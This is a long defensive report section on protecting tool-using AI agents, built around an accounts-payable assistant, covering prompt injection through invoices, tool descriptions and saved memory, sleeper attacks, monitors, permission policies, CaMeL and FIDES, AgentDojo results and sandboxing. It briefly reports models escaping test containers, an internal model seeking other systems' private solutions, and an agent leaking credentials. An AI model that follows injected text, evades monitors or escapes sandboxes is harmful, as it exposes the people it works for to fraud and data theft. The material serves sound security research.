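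Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. It gives three properties, A, B and C, and allows a session to have at most two of them while it runs on its own. If the task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must have some other reliable way of validating them. Meta's definitions are broader than Willison's:

| Willison's condition | Meta's property | In the accounts-payable assistant |
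|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | A: can process untrustworthy inputs | Emails and attachments from outside |
| Access to private data | B: can access sensitive systems or private data | Stored documents and supplier records; for Meta, also the connection to the bank |
| A way to send data out | C: can change state or communicate externally | `send_email`; for Meta, also `pay_invoice` |

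The assistant meets all three conditions under either definition. If the developer removes `send_email` and leaves no other way to send data out, the assistant no longer has the trifecta. But a hostile invoice could still influence a payment. The Rule of Two covers this risk because the session still reads outsiders' text, has access to the bank and can move money.

Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. A single tool can create it. GitHub's official MCP server could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them. Willison had seen similar attacks on more than a dozen AI products since 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Someone who connects one company's email tool to another's document tool has no vendor to do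 this for them.

Meta discusses three ways to repair an email agent, and each has a drawback in the accounts office. The first is to let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but invoices come from outsiders, and a trusted supplier's mailbox can be hacked. The second is to stop it from looking up suppliers or reaching the bank, which it needs to do its job. The third, and most practical, is to let it email only addresses in the supplier record and have a clerk approve each payment. This only works if the clerk reads what they approve. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted roughly 93% of its permission prompts, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

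A developer could also split the work, with one session reading the invoices and another making the payments. Meta counts a session as new only if it starts with a fresh context, so passing the invoice text to the payment session would undo the separation. Even a summary of the invoices can carry over an instruction. Anthropic warns that injections gain a new path if an agent trusts another agent's output more than a raw tool result because it came from "us".

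### What the two conditions miss

In *New prompt injection papers*, a November 2025 post, Willison pointed out that untrusted input (A) and the ability to change things (C) can do harm without any private data, though Meta's rule had labelled that combination safe. For instance, a hostile attachment might get the assistant to send abusive messages to suppliers in the company's name. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta accepted the point and changed its diagram.

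Some harms can occur without untrusted text. A version of the assistant that takes bills only from the company's own purchasing system would have B and C but not A. If the bank's confirmation of a payment were slow to arrive, the assistant could wrongly conclude that the payment had failed and pay again. Both payments would go to the correct account for the correct amount, and the session would satisfy the Rule of Two and lack the trifecta, but the company would have paid twice. The lost document in the STAC study is a similar case, because the instructions came from the user and nothing left the system.

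Neither condition was designed for these cases. Willison's is about stolen data, and Meta states that its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Both are still useful because a developer can apply them before the first session runs, without predicting what an attacker will write. A session that passes avoids one important class of attack, but someone still has to check what other harm its tools could do in combination.

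### Instructions in tools and memory

Tool descriptions are part of the context, so whoever writes one can give the model instructions before it reads any emails. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measures how often models call a malicious tool on WebMCP, a standard that lets websites offer tools to agents. Attacks that depended on the tool's wording succeeded between 0% and 78% of the time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with large differences between the three. Attacks that depended only on the tool's presence succeeded 82–100% of the time, almost as often as on models from 2024. Better models can detect a strange description, but that doesn't help when a malicious tool has a normal one.

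Approving a tool once is not enough if it runs on somebody else's server, because, as Anthropic points out, the tool's owner can change its behaviour at any time. With a locally installed tool, a developer can read the code and pin the version. Anthropic advises trying unreviewed remote tools on fake data first.

A tool that works as intended can also return hostile text. A connector to GitHub may pass every malware check and still load a poisoned project description into the context. In the accounts office, `lookup_supplier` reads the company's own database, but if suppliers enter their own contact details through a web form, anything they type there can reach the model as a tool result. Whether text is trustworthy depends on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the tool that fetched it.

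An attack can span several sessions, because many agents save notes about their work and load them the next time they start. Suppose that on Monday the assistant reads a hostile invoice and saves a false note about a supplier's payment terms. On Tuesday it opens no outside mail, but it loads the note and acts on it. A developer who applied the Rule of Two only to Tuesday's emails would conclude that A (untrusted input) was absent. Anthropic expects this risk to grow as agents keep more material between sessions, and thinks checks on what an agent loads at startup will have to become more common.

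An attack can be split across sessions, with an ordinary write to memory on Monday and an ordinary read on Tuesday. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that such an attack defeats every defence confined to a single session, because no one session holds evidence of both halves. It therefore recommends auditing memory across sessions. It also describes A-MemGuard, a defence that requires several sources to agree before the agent saves a memory. A-MemGuard reportedly stops over 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. In the accounts office, such a check might reject payment terms that appear only in one invoice. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests "sleeper" attacks that wait in an agent's memory, in its skills, or earlier in a long session until something triggers them.

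### What a check needs to know

A check that examines only the proposed call can't catch the double payment, because the second payment looks exactly like a correct first one. It also needs the session's history, which lists the invoice as already paid. History helps less with the salary leak, because the assistant also opens a file before sending an email in every legitimate confirmation. To catch the leak, the check needs to trace where the email's text came from. Catching Tuesday's false note requires both the history and the source of the data, since the check must trace the payment terms to a note and the note to an invoice from the day before.

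A checking model that rereads the whole trace before each call would read 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 entries over a session of 100 calls. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes keeping a short security record separate from the agent's context. Before each call, a small model updates the record with whatever matters for safety, such as an earlier attempt to reach confidential data, and then judges the proposed call against it. This reduced the success rate of STAC attacks from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks.

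That result is far better than any prompt in the STAC study achieved, although the comparison is not fair. Li and colleagues caution that researchers have tested monitors that keep a history on replays of fixed attack chains, but not against an attacker who plans new chains to get around the monitor. After an internal model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, OpenAI also concluded that judging single actions was not enough. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company added a monitor that reviews the whole trace.

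Tracking where data came from is harder than keeping a history because the model mixes everything it reads. Once the salary file and a public web page are in the same context, code outside the model can't determine which one a sentence in the model's output came from. Jiang and colleagues' program therefore treats anything the model writes afterwards as if it might contain the salaries, which is one form of data-flow enforcement.

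## Which rules on tool calls and data can be enforced outside the model?

A simple policy check might compare two account numbers before a payment, while a more complex one might track where each value in the payment came from. Designers of these checks can draw on half a century of work on operating systems, which also run software nobody fully trusts and must decide which of its requests to grant.

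### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them might be malicious, and they could write their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, found that the commercial operating systems of the time gave almost no protection against such a user. He proposed a reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt to use a program or a piece of data with a list of what the user may access. It has to meet three requirements:

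- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must run on every access, with no way round it.
- It must be small enough to test, exhaustively if necessary.

Tool calls suit this design well, because the program around the model executes every one of them. Developers can still break each requirement. An agent that can edit the file containing its own permissions can tamper with the monitor. If the accounts-payable assistant also had a tool for running code, and that code could connect to the bank, a payment could bypass the check on `pay_invoice`. Operating-system isolation can close such routes. A language model is a poor fit for the testing requirement because nobody can test one exhaustively, while code that compares two account numbers is only a few lines long and much easier to test.

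### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it if its next step would break a policy. Such a mechanism has a record of the run so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different data.

Let σ be a run, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and let P(σ) be true if the run is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can only enforce a policy that meets three conditions:

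1. The policy judges each run by itself. A system satisfies it if P(σ) is true for every run σ that the system can produce.
2. Nothing can redeem a bad beginning. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If P(σ) is false, there is some i for which P(σ[..i]) is false, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

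A policy that meets all three is a safety property. "The assistant never pays an unregistered account" is one, because once the assistant makes such a payment, the session has violated the policy, whatever happens afterwards.

The policy "The assistant eventually pays every bill it opens" is not a safety property. It fails the second condition because a session that ends with an unpaid bill violates the policy, but would satisfy it if one more call paid the bill. A monitor can't enforce the policy by halting the session, since that would leave the bill unpaid.

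A policy that forbids all information flow fails the first condition because no single trace can show whether it was violated. Whether an outsider can infer a salary from the assistant's emails depends on what the emails would have contained if the salary had been different. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter policy, which guarantees that no information flows. This is why the data-tracking systems described below refuse some harmless calls.

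Even some safety properties are unenforceable. The rule "the clerk never waits more than a minute for an answer" meets all three conditions, but halting the assistant cannot prevent a violation, because time keeps passing.

### A security automaton for the accounts office

Schneider writes safety properties as security automata. An automaton has states, including one or more starting states, and transitions that give the next state for each permitted step. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. If the automaton has a transition for the program's next step, the step goes ahead and the automaton changes state. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

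Schneider's first example prohibits sending any message after reading a file, a ban that is too broad for the accounts office. A more useful rule is that once the assistant has read untrusted content, it can't pay an account that is absent from the company's supplier register. If every email and file counts as untrusted, two states are enough:

| State | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (start) | `read_email` or `read_file` | Allow, and change to Exposed |
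| Clean | Any other call | Allow, and stay in Clean |
| Exposed | `pay_invoice` to an account absent from the register | No transition, so refuse |
| Exposed | Any other call | Allow, and stay in Exposed |

Suppose that a supplier's registered account ends in 4471 and the hostile invoice gives one ending in 9020. The two sessions run as follows:

| Step | Normal session | Attacked session |
|---|---|---|
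| 1 | `read_email`: allowed, state becomes Exposed | `read_email`: allowed, state becomes Exposed |
| 2 | `read_file` opens the invoice: allowed | `read_file` opens the hostile invoice: allowed |
| 3 | `lookup_supplier` returns 4471: allowed | `lookup_supplier` returns 4471: allowed |
| 4 | `pay_invoice` to 4471: allowed | `pay_invoice` to 9020: refused |
| 5 | `send_email` confirms the payment: allowed | The session has ended |

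The check itself has to look up the account in the register, because a hijacked model's output could falsely list 9020 as registered. The program could also return an error at step 4 and let the assistant go on to the next bill. Schneider shows that giving monitors this option doesn't change which policies they can enforce.

This rule lets a clerk open a new session, type in a new supplier's account number and have the assistant pay it before reading anything from outside, which a flat ban on unregistered accounts would prevent. A dishonest clerk could pay a friend the same way, so a company has to decide whether being able to pay new suppliers like this matters more than preventing that fraud.

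Automata can also store values. To prevent double payments, the monitor keeps a list of paid invoice numbers and refuses `pay_invoice` if the number is already on it. Two monitors running together enforce both policies, so the company can write this rule separately from the one on accounts. But each rule works only if its author lists every way to perform the action. If the bank later adds a `schedule_payment` tool and nobody updates the rules, the assistant can use it to pay anyone.

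### Permission rules with default refusal

Most permission systems check each call without remembering earlier ones. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. A policy for the accounts-payable assistant might be:

- Forbid `pay_invoice` if the amount is over £10,000.
- Allow `pay_invoice` if the account is in the supplier register.
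- Allow `read_email` and `lookup_supplier`.
- Allow `read_file` if the file is in the invoices or contracts folder.
- Allow `send_email` if the address is in the supplier register.

Progent checks the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones, and it refuses any call that matches neither. It therefore refuses a payment of £12,000 to a registered supplier. It also refuses to open the salary file, because no rule allows it, which prevents the salary leak without tracking data. A refusal can end the session, refer the call to the user or send the agent an explanation. Shi and colleagues normally send an explanation, so that the agent can try another way to finish the task.

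Companies already use similar rules for ordinary software. Cedar is a language for fine-grained authorisation policies, and Open Policy Agent is an open-source engine that evaluates policies for other programs. Shi's team considers existing policy languages unsuited to agents, because what an agent needs to do changes during a task. That is less of a problem for rules that stay the same for every task, like the one on supplier accounts.

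For rules that change, Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. In Shi's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack. The agent needs more permissions to do this, but a hostile email could also ask for more permissions.

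Progent treats policy updates that remove permissions differently from those that add them. When the model proposes a new policy, an SMT solver (a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together) checks whether the current policy already allows every tool call the new one would allow. If so, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person or a preset rule must approve it. A hostile email can therefore make the model propose a worse policy, but it can't add a permission without that approval.

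### Fixing the plan first

Another way to protect an agent is to have it plan the whole task before it reads any untrusted text. If asked to pay an invoice, the agent would commit to opening the file, looking up the supplier, paying and sending a confirmation. Malicious text in the invoice could not add a step because the plan would already be fixed when the file was opened.

A language model still has to extract the supplier's name and the amount from the invoice. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the work between a privileged model, which plans the task and never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. If instructions in the invoice take over the quarantined model, it can at most return a wrong answer.

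Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. The privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. For the accounts-payable assistant, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
invoice = read_file("invoices/0412.pdf")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the supplier and the amount", invoice)
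account = lookup_supplier(bill.supplier)
pay_invoice(account, bill.amount)
```

The interpreter calls the tools and stores each answer from the quarantined model in a variable. The invoice can change the contents of `bill`, but it can't add a line to the plan. CaMeL separates control flow (which calls happen and in what order) from the data that passes through the calls.

Separation alone does not protect the data. If the privileged model had written a plan that took the account number from the invoice instead of looking it up, the interpreter would have followed that plan and paid the fraudster. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as a short Python function checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. A policy that rejects account numbers taken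 from invoices would stop the payment to the fraudster.

That policy is harder to write if a label carries over to everything derived from a value, as it does in CaMeLoT. Even the account in the better plan then depends partly on the invoice, which supplied the name for the lookup. The policy has to accept accounts that the register returned for an untrusted name but refuse those taken directly from the invoice. A hostile invoice could then name a different registered supplier, but it couldn't introduce a new account.

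Because the plan exists as a program before it runs, a system can also check properties that Schneider's monitors can't enforce. His result covers only mechanisms that observe a run as it happens, not those that analyse the program in advance. CaMeLoT adds such an analysis to CaMeL. It converts the plan into a finite-state model, and a model checker explores every path through that model to check it against rules about the whole session. In one of Nikolaou's examples, a security agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens.

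If the plan fails the check, the model checker returns a path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model can repair the plan before the agent calls any tools. CaMeL by itself would detect a missing approval only when it reached the step that needed it. However, the analysis rejects some safe plans because it treats loops as if they could run any number of times. It also can't guarantee that planned actions will succeed. For example, a plan may include paying every bill, but the bank could still reject a payment.

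### Labels on everything the model reads

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), keeps a planner that chooses its calls one at a time and controls what that planner can read. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read it.

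For example, suppose the HR manager and the finance director may read the salary file, while the finance director and the clerk may read a supplier's contract. Only the finance director may then read a summary of both documents. The model's context also has a label that covers everything in it, and whatever the model writes inherits this label, much as in Jiang's program.

Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two policies:

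- A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the model proposed it in a trusted context and its arguments are trusted. A developer can relax the condition on particular arguments.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this policy "permitted flow".

The confidentiality policy would stop the salary leak even if the salaries were in a summary. It would limit what an attacker gained from an injection, but it wouldn't prevent the injection from influencing the agent.

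With a basic planner, these policies soon block the assistant's work. Reading the first email makes the context untrusted, and the assistant can make no payments for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by hiding any data that would change the context's label. The planner receives only a variable name, which it can pass to another tool or to a quarantined model without reading the contents. The context stays trusted, so the planner can still propose consequential calls.

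Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text to choose the next step. In one of Costa's examples, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model may give the planner only a yes or no answer. A hostile email can cause the wrong answer, but one bit is too small to contain an instruction. Developers can also let the quarantined model choose from a fixed list, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding the email. The attacker can then influence which listed action the agent takes, but can't add an action to the list.

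FIDES tracks data that passes directly between places, but does not track what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the assistant emailed one supplier when a salary was above £50,000 and another when it was below, the suppliers could learn something about the salary even though neither email mentioned it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would require blocking almost every call that outsiders can observe once the agent has read confidential data. Such a restriction would be close to Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file.

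### What AgentDojo measures

A monitor can satisfy any safety property by halting every session before its first step. Security results for these systems therefore mean little without a measure of how much work the agent still gets done. AgentDojo measures both security and task completion.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains four simulated environments: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. One attacker goal in that environment is to make the agent send as much money as possible to another account. The attack text is placed where the agent will read it during the user's task.

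The benchmark produces three figures:

- the share of user tasks completed when there is no attack;
- the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task under attack, without harmful side effects;
- the attack success rate across the test cases.

Code scores each session by inspecting the environment afterwards, for instance to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. Researchers still use the benchmark; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it.

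### How the systems performed

In Shi's tests with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, counting each test case once, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. The system automatically approved every request for wider permissions, so the result depends on the policy-writing model rarely proposing the permissions an attacker needed, not on the guarantee that hostile text can't widen a policy without approval.

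With a policy written from the user's request and never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval, few enough that a person might read them. Progent also reduced the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which was already more resistant, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Costa's team tested FIDES in 2025, also with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent with no policy checks, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with them. The researchers excluded cases that they thought AgentDojo had scored incorrectly or that their policies deliberately allowed. AgentDojo's own scoring showed three successful attacks against FIDES with its policy checks on, all in Slack.

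The effect on ordinary work was large. The table below shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column shows the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues class as data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of calls solves the task for all possible data.

| Environment | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Data-dependent tasks |
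|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the agent it has now. Averaged equally over the four environments, the basic agent without policies completed 84% of tasks and FIDES with policies completed 50%. Costa and colleagues instead emphasise the comparison under the same kind of policies, where FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent.

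Some of this loss comes from GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic agent doubled to 16 points. Both models are old, so current ones may well do better.

The evidence on CaMeL is less precise. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's AgentDojo results, saying it stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance, but gives no percentages. Shi's team, whose system competes with CaMeL, lists reduced task performance among CaMeL's drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to groups of agents, predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

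These results differ in kind from those of the prompts and filters that Nasr's team broke with adaptive attacks. An attacker can't add an account to the supplier register by rewording an invoice. An adaptive attacker would have to target whatever the design leaves to judgement, such as the model that writes Progent's policies or the person who approves its requests. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack against users who approve too much, and report that Progent still substantially reduced the attack's success.

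### Who writes the rules and labels?

FIDES's perfect score is partly due to how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but a company has no list of the fields that attackers will use. If it mistakenly labels a supplier-editable register as trusted, FIDES will still enforce that label.

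Progent leaves much of the rule-writing to a language model, which can make mistakes. On another benchmark, ASB, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of the tools the task needed. When the researchers wrote the rules by hand, knowing which tools to trust, no attacks succeeded. Writing rules by hand is probably feasible for the accounts-payable assistant, which has five tools and one main job. But a general office assistant may receive a different request every few minutes, and nobody can write new rules for each one.

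### When the plan depends on untrusted text

FIDES can block work that companies want done, as the banking tasks show. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Once the planner has read the file, FIDES treats the context as untrusted and blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count most such failures as intended.

Better tools can remove some of the conflict. If the company keeps a supplier register, the assistant doesn't need to take instructions from an invoice. For every invoice, it can follow the same plan of extracting the name and amount, looking up the account in the register and paying. But if a real supplier writes that half of the bill is now due to a subsidiary, the right sequence of calls depends on what the supplier wrote. The developer can add split payments to the permitted choices, have a person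 approve the change, or leave such bills to the clerk.

### What permitted data can still do

Under FIDES's strictest policy for payments, the amount must also come from a trusted source. A sample rule in CaMeLoT likewise prohibits sending money if untrusted data influenced the recipient or the amount. Both rules would block a payment whose amount came from an ordinary invoice. If the company lets the amount come from the invoice, a supplier can charge £9,000 for £900 of work, and every check described so far will allow the payment. The policy check can catch this only if it has a trusted figure to compare with the invoice, such as the amount on the company's purchase order.

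Attackers can do subtler damage through text. In Costa's example of an agent that summarises emails, an attacker could use an email to tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The planner would still make the right calls in the right order, but it would send the user's colleague a blank message. Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's text either, and it can't prevent what Shi and colleagues call preference manipulation, in which an attacker persuades an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

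According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, work on such systems generally assumes that the user, the planner's model and the tools' code are trustworthy. The assumption about users fails if an employee pastes in a stranger's prompt, as in Anthropic's internal exercise with Claude Code. CaMeL would treat the stranger's instructions as the user's request and write a plan to carry them out. Only a policy on what data may leave the system could then stop a leak. Fixing the plan in advance wouldn't have prevented the harmful chains in the STAC study either, because they also came from the user. A monitor could still enforce a rule against deleting the last copy of a document, but someone would have to write that rule beforehand.

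### Use in agent products

Simple permission rules are already in commercial use, for instance in the proxies of two Anthropic products. Shi's team connected Progent to the development kits LangChain and OpenAI Agents SDK and to the coding agent OpenHands, and attack success rates fell to around 1%. The researchers built these connections themselves, so their work shows that the method is practical but not that the products' makers have adopted it. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe publicly available software that separates the actions a model proposes from those the host program authorises, but they claim no formal safety guarantees.

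It is unclear whether any widely used agent product had adopted the two-model pattern or information-flow labels by late 2026. Both take more development work than permission rules. CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture, and FIDES requires labeled data sources before it can start. Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools, but in that position it can't check tools built into the agent.

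## What do sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials guarantee?

A policy check covers only the tool calls it receives. Suppose the company gives the accounts-payable assistant a sixth tool, `run_code`, to write and run small programs that reconcile spreadsheets. The check can inspect a program before it starts, but the running program can then open files, connect to websites and start other programs without making another tool call. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the reason for enforcing limits in the operating system, which controls every program's access to files and the network.

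### Isolating the code

Programs need the kernel, the core of an operating system, to open a file or make a network connection. A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel applies to those requests. For `run_code`, the rules might allow reading the invoices folder and writing to one working folder. They also cover any programs that the code starts.

A container gives the code its own files, processes and network connections. If the salary file isn't in the container, the code can't open it. But the container still shares the host computer's kernel, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) points out that a single kernel flaw can be enough for an escape. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of the container's kernel requests itself. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and malicious code that defeats it still has to get past the hypervisor, the software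 that runs the virtual machine.

Anthropic rates the options as follows in its deployment guide:

| Mechanism | Kernel the code uses | Strength of isolation | Performance overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | Good | Very low |
| Container | The host's | Depends on the setup | Low |
| Container with gVisor | Mostly gVisor's substitute | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high |
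| Virtual machine | Its own | Excellent if set up correctly | High |

The overhead of a virtual machine can be small. Firecracker, a stripped-down design, starts one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. Fast starts make it practical to give each session a new sandbox and delete it afterwards, so nothing left in it can affect the next session. Deleting the sandbox wouldn't remove a false note that the assistant had saved somewhere else.

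Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (March 2026) that advanced models reliably escaped test containers with common configuration mistakes. None solved the hardest scenarios, and every escape used a flaw that was already public.

### Files and network connections

Code in a container or virtual machine can reach only the host folders that somebody has mounted (made visible inside it). Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, offers three kinds of mount: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. A mount without deletion would have blocked the chain in the STAC study that destroyed the last copy of a document, though a program with write access could presumably still overwrite the file. An operator can also send the agent's changes to a separate layer, where a person inspects them before applying them to the real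 files. Read-only mounts prevent damage but not disclosure, and project folders often contain passwords that somebody forgot to remove.

Egress control reduces the risk of disclosure by restricting where an agent can send data. Typically, the sandbox has no direct network connection, and all traffic goes through an outside proxy that only forwards requests to domains on an allowlist. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits, because a hijacked agent can send out any file it can read if the network is unrestricted, and can alter the system to get network access if file access is unrestricted.

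The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox allows or blocks connections based on the domain name the program supplies, and by default it doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code may therefore reach hosts that aren't on the allowlist. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic gives a stronger guarantee, but the operator has to install and manage its certificates.

### Credentials the session never holds

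If the program around the model puts the supplier database's password in the sandbox, any code that runs there can read it. Anthropic recommends leaving the password with a proxy outside:

1. The code sends its request without a password.
2. The proxy compares the destination with a list of permitted ones.
3. It adds the password and forwards the request.
4. It returns the answer to the sandbox.

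*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a stricter version. The virtual machine holds only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in one part of the request, and only if the host matches exactly. The proxy also removes the credential from responses, in case a service sends it back.

An agent can't reveal a password it never receives, but it can still use that password through a proxy that adds it to requests. If the proxy attached the company's full banking credentials to every request, the agent could empty the account without reading them. The credential itself therefore has to be narrow. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When the agent submits code, the proxy checks that the code is going to the permitted branch of the project before it attaches the real GitHub token.

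Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. If the assistant's token expires after 30 minutes, a thief can do whatever it permits until then, but can't use it the next day. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that attackers can steal tokens that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre separately advises using temporary credentials and withdrawing elevated access when the task is done, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

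The agencies' guidance includes a fictional case similar to that of the accounts office. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. The attacker would have gained much less if reading contracts and approving payments had required separate credentials.

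### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic combines these mechanisms differently in its three main agent products:

| | claude.ai running code | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Process sandbox on the developer's machine | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What a hijacked agent can reach | The temporary container | The local workspace | The folders the user has mounted |
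| What it requires of the user | Nothing | Understanding shell commands | Choosing the folders |
| Delay | Starting a container | Very little | Starting a full virtual machine |

The agent in claude.ai can do the least harm, but it is also the least useful, because it can't access the user's own files. Claude Code can work on those files, and it relies on a developer to judge unusual requests. Anthropic didn't think office workers should have to judge such requests, so it gave Cowork a boundary that doesn't depend on them reading commands. The clerk who uses the accounts-payable assistant is in the same position.

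Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not its file tools, its MCP servers or its hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. Anthropic therefore says that the shell sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work, and that the whole program should run inside a boundary in that case. Claude Code can also ask the user to let a failed command run outside the sandbox, unless the operator has turned this option off.

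Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help fix the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside, which it says had minimal impact on security. It also moved local MCP servers outside, so the virtual machine no longer isolates them and administrators have to decide which ones to trust.

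### Asking a person instead

Claude Code originally relied on human approval: it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed one, ran a command or used the network. Users showed approval fatigue within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the approval rate had risen from roughly 93% to 97% by August 2026. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than repeated command prompts.

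Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the classifier in auto mode blocked a far larger share of the commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

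A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the agent doesn't need approval for actions that stay inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut these prompts by 84%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing prevented. Fewer prompts may help people concentrate, but even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, since somebody has to configure each new capability. An informal survey in Prasakis's *SideKernel* (2026) found that fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents mainly through his own professional and university networks, so the figure is only a rough indication.

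### The phished employee

In a February 2026 exercise, an employee pasted a colleague's hostile prompt into Claude Code, and Claude nearly always sent out the employee's cloud credentials. Neither approval nor training would have helped much. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences evaluate actions by what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to catch. It adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would also have sent the credentials.

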